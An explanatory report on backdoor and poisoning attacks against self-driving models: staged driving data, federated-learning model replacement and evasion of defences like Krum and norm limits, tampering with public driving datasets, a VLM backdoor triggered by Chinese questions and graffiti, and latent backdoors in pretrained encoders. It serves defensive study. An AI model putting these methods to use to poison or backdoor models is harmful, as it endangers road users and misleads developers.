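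Neither team staged its attack on a road, though Messaoud and colleagues suggest that an attacker could record their own driving. To stage the first attack, one driver would have to brake behind another, who then brakes or turns, depending on which false pattern the attacker wants the model to learn. Poisoning 5% of the 32,186 training examples in nuScenes would take about 1,600 examples. One manoeuvre might supply several, since the dataset averages roughly 50 examples per 20-second scene, but the drivers would still have to repeat it many times in view of recording cars. The second attack requires access to the map files, because a driver cannot bend the lanes in a developer's map, and comparing the maps with a trusted copy should expose it.

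Messaoud and colleagues also looked for ways to find poisoned examples. Checking for vehicles that leave the road helped with the right turn, because poisoning 10% of examples raised the share of such events from 5% to 9%, but it did not help with braking. They then grouped similar future paths and calculated that a person could find a poisoned example with 99% probability by inspecting fewer than 200 samples. But if 5% of examples are poisoned, inspecting 90 random samples gives the same probability. In the conference version, Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues (2024) report that none of their defences beat random inspection, although their conclusion recommends grouping.

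Both calculations assume that the inspector recognises a poisoned path on sight. That is plausible for an edited path that runs off the road or shows unnatural braking. A staged path would come from a real car braking, so each clip would look like ordinary driving. To detect the poisoning, an inspector would have to compare clips and notice that the same pair of manoeuvres, or the same two cars, kept appearing together.

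## Simulations of federated learning across vehicles

In federated learning, the recordings stay in the cars, so an inspector has no clips to compare. No published study appears to have poisoned a real fleet that trains this way. The evidence comes from simulations, many of which use small photographs or text instead of driving data.

### Averaging and model replacement

Training runs in rounds. The server sends the current model to a random selection of cars. Each car trains the model on its own recordings and returns the difference between the result and the version it received. The server then combines these differences by federated averaging. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, write this step as

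$$G^{t+1} = G^{t} + \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left( L_i^{t+1} - G^{t} \right)$$

where G^t is the shared model in round t, L_i is the model of car i after its own training, n is the number of cars in the federation and m is the number selected. The factor η sets how far the shared model moves. If η = n/m, the new model is simply the average of the m local models.

Averaging dilutes a lone attacker's update. Suppose the server selects ten cars, one weight in the shared model is 0.50, and the attacker's backdoor works only if that weight is 0.80. The nine honest cars leave the weight at about 0.50. If the attacker sends a change of +0.30, the average rises only to 0.53, and later rounds will probably undo that. But if the attacker sends +3.00, the average rises to 0.80.

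Model replacement does this for every weight at once. The attacker trains a backdoored model X and submits

$$\tilde{L} = G^{t} + \frac{n}{\eta}\,(X - G^{t})$$

so that the shared model becomes approximately X after averaging. The method works best late in training, when the honest cars' changes nearly cancel out.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested backdoor attacks on federated learning using CIFAR-10, with 100 participants, ten of them selected per round. Their backdoors made the model classify cars with an unusual feature, such as racing stripes, as birds. By scaling its update, one attacker raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% in a single round, after which the rate slowly declined. An attacker who only poisoned local images failed to plant the backdoor in one round. Over many rounds, controlling 1% of participants and scaling their updates worked as well as poisoning the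 data of 20%.

Scaling does not always help this much. *Curse or Redemption?* (2021), a study of how differences between participants' data affect such attacks, reports that multiplying the malicious weights by 5 or 10 raised the success rate only slightly and lowered the model's accuracy.

### What the server can check

A scaled update is unusually large, so the simplest defence limits its size. The server measures the norm of each update u, which is its overall length, and shrinks any update that exceeds a limit τ:

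$$u \leftarrow u \cdot \min\left(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\lVert u \rVert_2}\right)$$

In the example, a limit of 0.30 would shrink the attacker's +3.00 back to +0.30, and the weight would end at 0.53 again. The attacker can still push the model in a harmful direction, but needs more cars or more rounds.

Researchers disagree about how well limiting the norm of participants' updates prevents backdoors. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) reports that, on handwritten characters, a norm limit and a little random noise reduced backdoors without hurting overall performance. Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who tested a model that predicted words in Reddit posts, found that a backdoor still worked when the attacker controlled 50 of the 1,000 participants in a round, and that limits tight enough to stop it made the model much worse at its ordinary task. In another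 test on Reddit posts, *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that three backdoors still succeeded 60% to 70% of the time under a norm limit.

Robust aggregation rules limit the influence of outliers. For each update, Krum adds up the distances to its m − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where m is the number of cars and f is the number of attackers the server expects. It keeps only the update with the smallest total. Multi-Krum repeats the selection to choose several updates and averages them. For each weight, trimmed mean sorts the proposed values, discards a set number at each end and averages the rest. In the example, it would discard the +3.00.

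FLTrust needs a small trusted dataset on the server. The server calculates its own update u₀ from that data and gives each car's update the weight

$$w_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{u_i \cdot u_0}{\lVert u_i \rVert\, \lVert u_0 \rVert}\right)$$

FLTrust gives an update a weight near 1 if it points in the same direction as the server's own update, and zero if it points the opposite way. It also rescales every update to the length of the server's, which removes the benefit of sending a large one.

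An attacker can try to make a malicious update look typical. Honest updates differ widely because participants have different data, so Bagdasaryan and colleagues could place a backdoored model close to the current shared model, where Krum was likely to select it. Krum then made the attack easier because it adopted that model whole instead of averaging it with others. Wan, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Data and Model Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Wireless Federated Learning*, point out that a participant might also overhear honest updates sent by radio and build a malicious one to resemble them.

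These rules also require the server to see each car's update, but secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that protects participants' privacy, reveals only the combined result. A carmaker that chose federated learning for privacy might therefore have to weaken that privacy to use Krum or FLTrust.

### Forty simulated cars

Garg and colleagues ran the most detailed test on driving data. They used the Zenseact Open Dataset, which contains camera images from 14 European countries, and trained a network to predict the car's path from one image. The correct path consisted of 17 points taken from the car's positioning records, so it required no annotator.

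Garg and colleagues divided 72,000 training images among 40 simulated cars and 30 rounds, which gave each car 60 new images per round. The server selected ten cars at random in each round. Four of the 40 cars were malicious, and the researchers gave the defences that number, which a real developer would not know.

One of their two attacks, FLStealth, tries to ruin the model without a trigger. A malicious car first trains an honest model θ_H. It then trains a harmful model θ_B by minimising

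$$-\kappa\, \ell(\theta_B) + \mathrm{MSE}(\theta_H, \theta_B)$$

where ℓ is the prediction error and MSE is the mean squared difference between the two sets of weights. Minimising the sum makes the predictions worse but keeps the weights close to honest ones. A smaller κ makes the attack weaker and harder to detect.

In the Off-Track Attack, a malicious car plants a backdoor by adding a red square, a tenth of the image's height, at a random position in 30% of its images (18 of 60) and bending the end of the recorded path to the right. Each group of ten cars had one malicious car on average, so about 3% of the images used for training were poisoned.

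The table shows the average prediction error over the last ten rounds, where lower is better. Garg and colleagues tested FLStealth against eight defences and the Off-Track Attack against six. Three of the defences measure error on images that the server holds. LFR measures how removing each car's update changes the combined model's error, Loss Defence measures the error of each car's own model, and LossFusion runs both and keeps the better result. PCA Defence excludes updates that differ from the rest.

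| Defence | No attack | FLStealth | Off-Track, ordinary images | Off-Track, images with the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | 342 billion | 3.19 | 3.52 |
| Krum | 3.56 | 5.42 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Multi-Krum | 3.46 | 4.69 | 3.24 | 3.30 |
| Trimmed mean | 3.16 | 3.26 million | Not tested | Not tested |
| FLTrust | 3.04 | 484 | 3.01 | 3.40 |
| PCA Defence | 3.26 | 2.19 billion | 3.27 | 3.48 |
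| LFR | 3.06 | 42.5 | 2.92 | 3.31 |
| Loss Defence | 3.03 | 3.03 | 2.99 | 3.18 |
| LossFusion | 2.99 | 3.09 | 3.08 | 3.28 |

FLStealth got past most rules that compare updates, but Loss Defence and LossFusion stopped it because the harmful models performed badly on the server's images. LFR sometimes failed when the server selected two attackers whose changes partly cancelled out. Removing either one made the combined model worse, so LFR kept both and excluded honest cars.

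A developer would notice an error of 484 before releasing the model. The Off-Track Attack is harder to notice, since the error on ordinary images stayed close to normal under every defence. The malicious updates also resembled honest ones because 70% of each attacker's images were untouched. Garg and colleagues conclude that none of the defences they tested against the attack were effective.

The error figures are less clear than that conclusion. Without a defence, the square raised the error by only 0.33, or about 10%. Loss Defence and LossFusion reduced that increase to about 0.2, and Garg and colleagues call them effective in one part of the paper and unsuccessful in another. With Multi-Krum the increase was only 0.06, but the researchers saw that the predicted paths still turned in response to the square.

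Average error is a poor measure of this backdoor because the attack changed only the last five of the 17 points, roughly 95 to 155 metres ahead. If all the extra error fell on those points, a gap of 0.33 in the average would mean about 1.1 per altered point. A car that recalculates its path as it drives might also keep finding the turn about 95 metres ahead instead of leaving the road at once. The simulation did not include driving, so it did not test this.

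Garg and colleagues also do not report how an honestly trained model performs on images with the square, so part of the gap could come from the square itself. But in one run the error on marked images rose towards the end of training, which suggests that the model learned the backdoor. In a more realistic test, limited to one scene, they photographed a person on a road holding a computer screen with the pattern on it. The model predicted a path to the right, but predicted a reasonable path for the same scene with the person edited out.

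The researchers call their random division of the images unrealistic. A real car records many similar frames from the same roads in the same weather, so updates from honest cars would differ more from one another. This would make it harder for rules such as Krum to distinguish an attacker's update from that of a car in an unusual place. It might also change how well the backdoor survives averaging, so the effect on the attack's success is uncertain.

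### Other vehicle simulations

In *Defense via Behavior Attestation against Attacks in Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Badu-Marfo, Al Mallah and Farooq (2024) proposed judging participants by their behaviour over many rounds. The server checks whether a participant's model approaches the shared one, whether its successive updates point in similar directions and whether its predictions improve. They tested this on traffic-speed prediction with five participants, where the attackers sometimes or always sent random weights. A backdoor attacker trains on mostly ordinary data, so its history might look normal.

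More recent vehicle studies also cover tasks other than recognising objects in camera images. *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2025) studied threat detection, with vehicle positions as the trigger. When a vehicle trained alone, poisoning less than 10% of its data made the model classify 90% of triggered threats as benign. The study reports that combining models across vehicles made them more resilient. This is consistent with the dilution in the averaging formula, but position data is much simpler than video.

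*Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers models that learn from rewards. One of the attacks it describes, MARNet, coordinates several participants whose individual behaviour may look harmless. A defence that scores each vehicle separately could miss such an attack, even if it reliably catches a lone attacker.

### How often the server selects an attacker

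In the simulation by Garg and colleagues, the chance that a round includes none of the four attackers is

$$\frac{\binom{36}{10}}{\binom{40}{10}} \approx 0.30$$

About 21 of the 30 rounds include at least one malicious car. In about 4% of rounds, three or four of the ten cars are malicious, which is more than trimmed mean can remove from either end with the settings used. A run of 30 rounds has a 72% chance of including at least one such round.

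Attackers supply 10% of all updates in the simulation, but their share could be far smaller in a large fleet. If ten cars in a million are malicious and the server selects 1,000 per round, attackers supply 0.001% of updates on average. The expected number of attackers per round is 10 × 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.01, so about 99% of rounds contain none, and the chance that any attacker takes part over 30 rounds is about 26%. Each malicious update also counts for a thousandth of the average, compared with a tenth in the simulation.

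Model replacement can still work in a large fleet if the server uses plain averaging. An attacker selected once in 100 rounds could multiply its update by 1,000, and the server would accept it. A limit on the norm of each update would weaken these rare malicious updates.

### The dispute over realistic attacker shares

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that researchers routinely assume far too many attackers. Earlier studies of attacks meant to ruin a model assumed that 20% to 50% of participants were malicious. For a phone keyboard with a billion installations, controlling 25% would mean controlling 250 million phones. The paper puts the practical maximum at 0.1% for attackers who tamper with local data and 0.01% for those who break into devices and rewrite updates. In a fleet of a million cars, those limits are 1,000 and 100 cars. The 10% share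 in the Off-Track experiment is 100 times the higher limit.

They also argue that controlling many devices is expensive and difficult, because an attacker has to buy or hack them, avoid detection and keep up with changes to the training software. Someone who could control a double-digit percentage of devices would probably be an insider with access to the server, and would not need to poison updates. Cars cost far more than the $25 phones in their estimate, but a single flaw in software shared by a whole fleet could let an attacker into many cars at once.

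In experiments on three standard datasets, a norm limit kept accuracy loss below one percentage point even when 1% of participants were malicious. It protected the model about as well as the more complicated rules and took much less computation. Multi-Krum, for example, would have to compare nearly 500,000 pairs of updates in a round with 1,000 cars.

But Shejwalkar and colleagues studied attacks on overall accuracy, not backdoors. They measured the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, so later damage would not count. This is reasonable if a developer can keep the best version. But a backdoor can leave accuracy unchanged, so the version with the highest accuracy may contain one. Their point about the number of attackers still applies in part, because Sun and colleagues found that, without defences, a backdoor's success depends largely on the share of attackers.

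Some vehicle federations would draw on far fewer than a million cars. In *Cybersecurity Threats in Connected and Automated Vehicles based Federated Learning Systems*, Al Mallah, Badu-Marfo and Farooq (2021) simulated a roadside unit in downtown Toronto that trained a traffic-speed model with nearby cars. The unit selected ten cars per round, or all of them if fewer were nearby. With ten cars nearby, a single attacker would make up 10% of the participants in every round. Unless the system verifies vehicle identities, an attacker can gain more influence by registering false cars. Ten false cars beside 30 honest ones would make a quarter of the pool malicious.

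A federation of carmakers would also be small. All of the companies would probably take part in every round, so random selection would offer no protection. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider deliberate sabotage unlikely in federations of companies because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their systems. They found that mislabelled data from the companies' users had no effect, but they did not test clean-label poisoning.

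Another reply is that attackers need not take part often if their backdoor lasts. Backdoors usually fade because honest updates overwrite the weights that contain them. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) uses the previous round's combined update to identify the weights that changed most, then avoids them and places the backdoor in weights that honest participants rarely change.

In a word-prediction test with a norm limit, an ordinary backdoor's success rate fell below 50% within 11 rounds of the attacker leaving. With Neurotoxin, it stayed above 50% for 67 rounds. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) describes a later method, Chameleon, that also keeps a backdoor working after the attackers stop. In a carmaker's system, a backdoor only has to last until engineers freeze a version for release. It then stays in customers' cars until the next update.

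An attacker with a durable backdoor still needs to be selected often enough. Zhang and colleagues gave their attacker at least 40 rounds, with one malicious device among the ten selected each time. In the million-car example, ten malicious cars would need about 4,000 rounds to be selected 40 times, and the average gap of 100 rounds would be longer than the 67 rounds the backdoor lasted in the test. With 100 malicious cars, the server would select one about every ten rounds, often enough to renew a backdoor before it faded. But each update would have a hundredth of the weight it had in the Neurotoxin test. No published experiment appears to have tried this with a driving model at that scale.

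## Public driving datasets: hosting, copying and tampering

An attacker has to control cars to poison a federated model. Public datasets are easier to reach, and one altered copy could affect everyone who downloads it. KITTI and nuScenes supplied data for several of the experiments described above. Waymo Open and BDD100K, a set of driving videos from the University of California, Berkeley, are two other large collections. How easily someone could tamper with these datasets depends on who holds the files, how people copy them, and whether a downloader can tell an altered copy from the original.

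### Who holds the files

KITTI's recordings are available from its own website. The *KITTI Vision Benchmark Suite* entry in the Registry of Open Data on AWS lists another copy on Amazon's cloud service, which the Max Planck Campus Tübingen manages. The robotaxi company Motional manages nuScenes, and the registry's *nuScenes* entry shows that anyone can read the files in Amazon's storage without signing in. Amazon generally does not maintain these datasets, according to the registry.

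By contrast, Waymo and Berkeley require users of the other two datasets to register. Voxel51, which makes software for managing image collections, sends its users to Berkeley for BDD100K. *Prepare Datasets*, a guide on GitHub to training models on BDD100K, also starts with the official download.

A downloader can verify a copy if the publisher provides a cryptographic hash, or checksum, for each file. A function such as SHA-256 converts a file of any size into a short string, and changing a single label produces a different string. The downloader computes the hash of the copy and compares it with the published one. A match shows that the copy is identical to the original, but not that the original was free of poisoned data. An attacker who can replace an archive may also be able to replace the hash beside it. A digital signature protects against this substitution because only the holder of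 the private key can produce a valid one.

| Dataset | Official source | Checksums or signatures | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | KITTI's website, with a copy on Amazon's cloud | None on its home page or raw-data page | Not allowed |
| nuScenes | Motional, with files on Amazon's cloud | None in the Amazon listing | Under a separate licence |
| Waymo Open | Waymo, after registration | Not mentioned in its FAQ | Only under a separate licence, on request |
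| BDD100K | Berkeley, after registration | Unclear | Unclear |

Registered users of Waymo Open and BDD100K may receive checksums with their downloads. Checksums for some smaller datasets are public. E and Breckon's *MD5 file checksums for Dur360BEV research data collection 2024-03-12* provides them for a driving dataset from Durham University. Because of a known weakness in MD5, someone who prepares both files can give a harmless archive and a poisoned one the same hash. But there is no practical way to make a poisoned file match the hash of an archive that someone else prepared.

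On 7 September 2026, KITTI restored its servers to a backup from 7 August and asked researchers to resubmit any results from the month between. Its notice gives no cause and does not suggest tampering. But without published hashes, outsiders can check the restored archives only against copies they downloaded earlier.

### What the licences allow

KITTI's Creative Commons licence forbids commercial use, and its website describes the data as for academic use only. Waymo's (2025) more specific licence forbids using its dataset, or a model trained on it, to operate a vehicle or to run a system that serves customers. The terms also cover new datasets that such a model generates, so a developer who trained an automatic labeller on Waymo Open probably could not use the resulting labels commercially. Waymo's *FAQ* rules out even a temporary object detector for a prototype on a test track, but it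 allows a technology company's researchers to experiment with the data and publish their methods.

Motional's dataset is free for researchers, according to its *nuScenes* page, and The Robot Report says companies can buy a commercial licence. Squirrel-datasets-core's *Berkeley Deep Drive Semantic Segmentation (BDD100K)* lists BDD100K's licence as BSD 3-Clause, which allows commercial use. That is a third party's description, and the licence might apply to Berkeley's software rather than its footage.

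Research models are therefore directly exposed to tampering with these datasets. A developer that follows the licences would not train a production model on KITTI or Waymo Open, but could train one on nuScenes after paying for the right. However, an engineer could ignore or misread a licence, and outsiders would have no easy way to find out.

Public data can also influence production indirectly. A company might choose a model design because it performed well on KITTI, then train it from scratch on its own recordings. A backdoor in the public data would not carry over that way, but it could if the company reused the trained weights. Altering a public download of Waymo's dataset would not change Waymo's internal files, and Waymo describes the public dataset as only a fraction of what it trains its driving software on.

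### Attacks on datasets gathered from the web

Most poisoning research assumes that the attacker can already change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined how an attacker could do so. Many large image collections are only lists of web addresses and captions. The publisher compiles the list once, and each user later downloads the images from the original websites.

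In split-view poisoning, the attacker changes an image after the publisher has listed it. Website owners sometimes let their domain names expire, and anyone can then buy them and put different images at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 of its 408 million images, for $60. They bought six expired domains for each dataset they monitored and returned an error message to every request. They logged more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

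The attacker cannot change the captions, but can choose to replace images whose captions already name the desired class. In a test on a local copy, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained an image-and-text model on it. The attack, which was targeted poisoning rather than a backdoor, changed the model's classification of a chosen image 60% of the time. The researchers also searched two datasets for signs that anyone had used the method and found none.

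Frontrunning poisoning targets collections that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. Moderators often remove vandalism within minutes, but a training set built from a saved snapshot keeps whatever the page contained at that moment. Wikipedia's software copies articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker can estimate when it will reach article i:

$$\hat{t}_i = t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

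Here t₀ is the start of the current snapshot, and the other two times are when the previous snapshot reached that article and when that snapshot began. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edit records that well-timed edits could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. They ignored limits on how fast one person can edit. Copying articles in random order, or holding a snapshot for a day while moderators correct it, would make the attack harder.

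Checking images against their hashes stops split-view poisoning, but it also rejects images with harmless changes. Of 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes, so strict checking would have discarded the other 1.8 million. Hashes also protect only users who check them. Two older face datasets published hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could verify them.

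### Fixed archives and their copies

Neither attack works directly on the official copies of the four driving datasets. The publishers distribute the recordings themselves, so there are no outside web addresses to take over, and the public cannot edit the files before a snapshot. An attacker would have to break into the publisher's server or storage account, or take over the publisher's domain. Hashes would also work better here than for a list of web images, because a fixed archive should not change between releases.

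The archives sometimes change, however. According to KITTI's log, its colour images were replaced in July 2012 to repair a broken test image, and the files of car positions were replaced in October 2013. Two copies can therefore differ even if nobody has tampered with either. Waymo gives its releases version numbers, which makes differences easier to explain.

Unofficial copies are easier to tamper with. Academic Torrents lists user-hosted KITTI files under *Vision meets Robotics*, and the data-sharing site DagsHub has another copy under *KITTI Vision Benchmark Suite*. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, dgural offers a converted version of BDD100K (*bdd100k*), and mickeykang offers part of Waymo Open (*Ev-Waymo*). Nothing suggests that any of these copies is malicious, but whoever controls such an account could change the files after others had checked them, which would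 have the same effect as split-view poisoning. Users can protect themselves by recording the exact version they inspected and downloading only that one.

Converted copies are harder to verify because changing the format changes every hash. A user would have to convert the official files independently and compare the images and labels. An attacker could also tamper with the conversion software. KITTI's *Raw data* page links to a download script that a user contributed and to two outside tools that convert recordings for robotics software. A tampered converter could delete the bounding boxes of certain pedestrians as it wrote the new files, even if the original archive was genuine and its hash was correct.

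The same page links to extra labels for moving objects made by outside researchers, and the project's own website has a larger version. If that site's domain expired, someone could buy it and replace the labels, and visitors would still arrive from KITTI's official page. *Additional BDD100K Context Annotations* adds details such as weather and lighting to about 80,000 BDD100K images. Frontrunning could work on a shared annotation project that accepted outside contributions and released versions on predictable dates.

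Errors can also spread from one official dataset to another. Waymo used a model trained on its Perception Dataset to label its Motion Dataset, following the offboard method that Qi and colleagues described. A systematic error in the first dataset could therefore appear in the second even if no one tampered with the second dataset's files.

In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet public datasets fully. Checking that a copy matches the original takes much less work, but the user must still trust the original publisher and everyone who added labels.

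### A backdoor in driving questions and answers

DriveLM-nuScenes, one such added layer, consists of questions and answers about what is on the road in nuScenes scenes, what might happen next and what the car should do. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, used it to plant a backdoor in two small vision-language models, with 235 million and 769 million parameters.

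Wang and colleagues used a trigger with two parts. They added graffiti to walls in the camera images with an image generator, and they translated the question from English into Chinese. The backdoored model was meant to give the attacker's answer when both parts were present. They also trained separate models with only one part of the trigger. The table shows the attack success rate for each share of poisoned training examples.

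| Model | Trigger | 2.5% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Graffiti and Chinese | 75% | 85% | 100% |
| Smaller | Chinese only | 60% | 95% | 100% |
| Smaller | Graffiti only | 10% | 15% | 65% |
| Larger | Graffiti and Chinese | 75% | 95% | 100% |
| Larger | Chinese only | 95% | 90% | 100% |
| Larger | Graffiti only | 5% | 10% | 20% |

The attack's success depended mostly on the Chinese question, because a change of language is a very clear signal in a dataset of English questions, while graffiti is a small part of a busy image. Someone painting a wall beside a road could supply only the graffiti, which was an unreliable trigger in the larger model even at the highest poisoning rate. In a finished car, the question would come from the developer's software or a passenger, so the attacker would also need a way to control its language.

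All the success rates are multiples of 5%, so the test may have used as few as 20 marked examples, in which case the difference between 75% and 85% would be two answers. The success rate at the highest poisoning rate is 90% in the paper's abstract but 100% in its results tables. The evidence is mixed for Wang and colleagues' claim that the backdoor improved the models' ordinary answers. At the 10% poisoning rate, the smaller model's score for matching individual words in the reference answers rose from 62.0 to 65.5, while two other measures of answer quality fell slightly.

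The researchers edited the training data themselves and did not test how poisoned examples could enter the public dataset. Someone who publishes only questions and answers could add the Chinese questions but not the graffiti, because the images come from nuScenes. Checking the hashes of the nuScenes images would not detect the added questions. A simple search for questions in an unexpected language would find this trigger, but an attacker could choose an unusual English phrase instead.

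### Poison in generated point clouds

Developers can also enlarge a small public dataset with data augmentation. Some researchers have suggested that this dilutes poison, because generated examples tend to have the most common features of the originals. *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks*, presented in July 2026, tested this on 3D point clouds and found the opposite.

The experiment used two classes from ModelNet, a collection of computer-designed shapes, with 1,500 training files and 300 test files per class. The researchers poisoned some files of one class by removing half of their points at random, but left the labels correct. They trained one classifier directly on these files. For a second classifier, they first trained a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce objects that a second network cannot distinguish from the training examples.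 They then replaced the originals of that class with the generated objects.

At a poisoning rate of 40%, the reported attack success rate was 5.8% without the generator and 17.6% with it. At a rate of 10%, it was 1.2% and 6.4%. Each result is an average of five runs. These figures understate the damage to the target class because they are the number of additional missed objects divided by all 600 test files. As a share of the 300 target objects, the results at the 40% rate are about 12% and 35%.

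Unlike software that copies examples, a generator learns from the whole collection, so poisoned objects with missing points can affect the shape of everything it produces. Removing points at random may also harm a generator more than a classifier, which can still recognise a sparse object by its outline. The experiment included no trigger, so it shows that generation can amplify a general loss of quality, but not that a backdoor would survive.

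The study also estimates that the poisoning would have a 13% chance of affecting a vehicle's decision-making with the generator and a 4% chance without it. These estimates come from a model of how faults spread between a car's functions. The researchers set some of the model's probabilities by judgement and others using nuScenes, but they did not poison nuScenes or test a driving system.

### How long ordinary mistakes last

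Maintainers' correction records give some idea of how long a bad file could remain in a public dataset. KITTI's log is detailed enough for readers to compare release dates with later corrections.

| Material | Released | Corrected | Time until correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A broken test image for object detection | May 2012 | July 2012 | 8 weeks |
| Correct answers for the road-segmentation benchmark | September 2013 | April 2014 and February 2015 | 6 and 16 months |
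| Recorded car positions | March 2012 | October 2013 | 19 months |
| Depth and motion maps | March 2012 | November 2013 | 19 months |

Someone may have noticed these problems well before KITTI published a correction, and the log cannot include mistakes that nobody has found. Careful checking before release also misses some errors. In March 2024, Waymo corrected several small errors in its 3D labels, especially for motorcyclists.

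This is only indirect evidence about poisoning. People often find ordinary mistakes because they cause visible problems. KITTI's old position files, for example, produced strange results when researchers used them to calculate speed. A successful backdoor leaves ordinary results almost unchanged, so users have less reason to investigate, and an attacker can choose labels that look like plausible errors. But poisoned examples have to share a pattern, which could make the rest easy to find once someone recognises a few. Correcting the official files would not remove the poison from copies that people had already downloaded.

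## Experiments with backdoored pretrained models

A developer that excludes public recordings from its training set may still start from a network that someone else trained. Checking the developer's own footage and labels will not reveal a backdoor in that network. In the simplest case, the developer uses the network unchanged. *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (2024) considers a car that follows written instructions from a dishonest supplier's vision-language model. The model outputs sensible instructions until a football appears in the street, and then outputs an instruction to accelerate.

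More often, a developer trains the downloaded network further on its own data. Whether a backdoor survives depends mainly on which parts of the network this training changes.

### How clean data can complete a backdoor

The early layers of a pretrained network, called the backbone, turn an image x into a list of numbers f(x), called features, that describe what the image contains. The last layer, or head, turns those features into an answer for a particular task. In transfer learning, a developer keeps the backbone and trains a new head h, so the finished model computes h(f(x)).

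Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, showed that an attacker who controls only the original network can exploit this. Suppose the attacker wants a future model to classify stop signs with a certain sticker as speed-limit signs. The attacker adjusts the backbone until

$$f(x + \Delta) \approx f(x_{\text{speed}})$$

where x is any image, Δ is the sticker and x_speed is an ordinary picture of a speed-limit sign. The developer then trains a head on clean, correctly labelled signs. The head learns to answer "speed limit" for features like f(x_speed). A stop sign with the sticker produces almost the same features, so it gets the same answer.

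Yao and colleagues call this a latent backdoor, because the published network doesn't need a class for speed-limit signs. The attacker adds the class temporarily, using pictures of the target and of similar objects. The attacker then calculates a sticker pattern whose features are close to the target's, retrains the network to bring them closer, and removes the class before publishing. Anyone who tests the published network class by class will find nothing, since the target class is missing. Yao and colleagues tried the method on traffic signs, irises and politicians' faces. The attacker has to guess which classes a developer will add later, but that is easy for road signs.

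### What fine-tuning changes

A developer adapting a pretrained network with N layers might copy the first N − 1, add a new last layer, freeze the first K and train the rest. Freezing layers saves computation and lets the developer train with few images. When Yao and colleagues wrote their paper, tutorials from Google and Facebook suggested training only the last layer. An attacker who publishes a network can recommend which layers to freeze and put the backdoor in those. If the developer follows the advice, fine-tuning cannot remove the backdoor because it doesn't change the weights that produce the matching features.

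If the developer trains those layers too, the backdoor may fade, but clean training does not target it. Each training step changes the weights by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)$$

where L_clean is the loss on the developer's images and η sets the size of the step. None of those images contains the trigger, so a wrong answer to the trigger adds nothing to the loss. The backdoor weakens only if changes made for other reasons disturb it.

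Training on clean images may hardly change some weights. If a unit outputs zero for every clean image and becomes active only when it detects the sticker, then in many common designs the gradient for the weights into and out of that unit is exactly zero, so clean training does not change them. Real units are rarely this specialised, but Gu and colleagues found that backdoored networks contained filters dedicated to detecting the trigger. Later layers can still change so that the unit's signal leads to a different answer.

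The early experiments fit this account. The BadNets backdoor partly survived when the researchers retrained only the last layers on Swedish signs. Yao and colleagues tried four defences against latent backdoors. The only one that disrupted them was training several layers, which may reduce accuracy on ordinary images. That loss matters most to a customer with few images of its own. A driving developer with millions of clips could probably retrain the whole network without losing accuracy, though Yao and colleagues did not test training on that scale.

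Other processing can activate a backdoor instead of weakening it. Developers often speed up a finished network by setting some of its weights to zero in a regular pattern that graphics processors handle efficiently. In *Silent Until Sparse*, Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025) put a backdoor in weights that this step keeps. The full network behaves normally, so the weights that the step zeroes must be suppressing the backdoor. A developer that tested only the downloaded version would miss the backdoor, but testing the version installed in cars could reveal it.

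### Detectors built on a self-supervised encoder

Many backbones now come from self-supervised learning, in which a network called an encoder learns from unlabelled images. In *BadEncoder* (2021), Jia, Liu and Gong put a backdoor in a trained encoder, and classifiers built on it for several tasks all inherited the backdoor. They also tested the attack on an encoder from Google and on OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. The defences they tried were insufficient.

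Those experiments used the encoder to supply features for classifiers. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *SSL-OTA*, turned to object detectors and let fine-tuning change every layer. Their trigger was a small coloured square on a person, and they wanted the detector to label that person as a dog. They compared two attacks:

- The "naive attack" starts from a clean encoder. The attacker adds the square to some of the fine-tuning images and changes the labels from "person" to "dog", at a poisoning rate of 0.5%.
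- The "dual-source" attack poisons the fine-tuning images in the same way and also supplies a backdoored encoder. To make it, the attacker builds a working detector, trains it on other images that contain the square and false labels, and then extracts its encoder.

| Detector and fine-tuning data | Success, poisoned data only | Success, poisoned data and encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, PASCAL VOC | 72.6% | 86.6% |
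| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 70.0% | 70.3% |
| Mask R-CNN, COCO | 70.5% | 71.6% |

The backdoored encoder added 14 percentage points on PASCAL VOC but almost nothing on COCO. Wang and colleagues suggest that COCO's many small objects and varied scenes weaken the effect. COCO is also much larger, so the same poisoning rate supplies more poisoned examples, which may leave less for the encoder to contribute.

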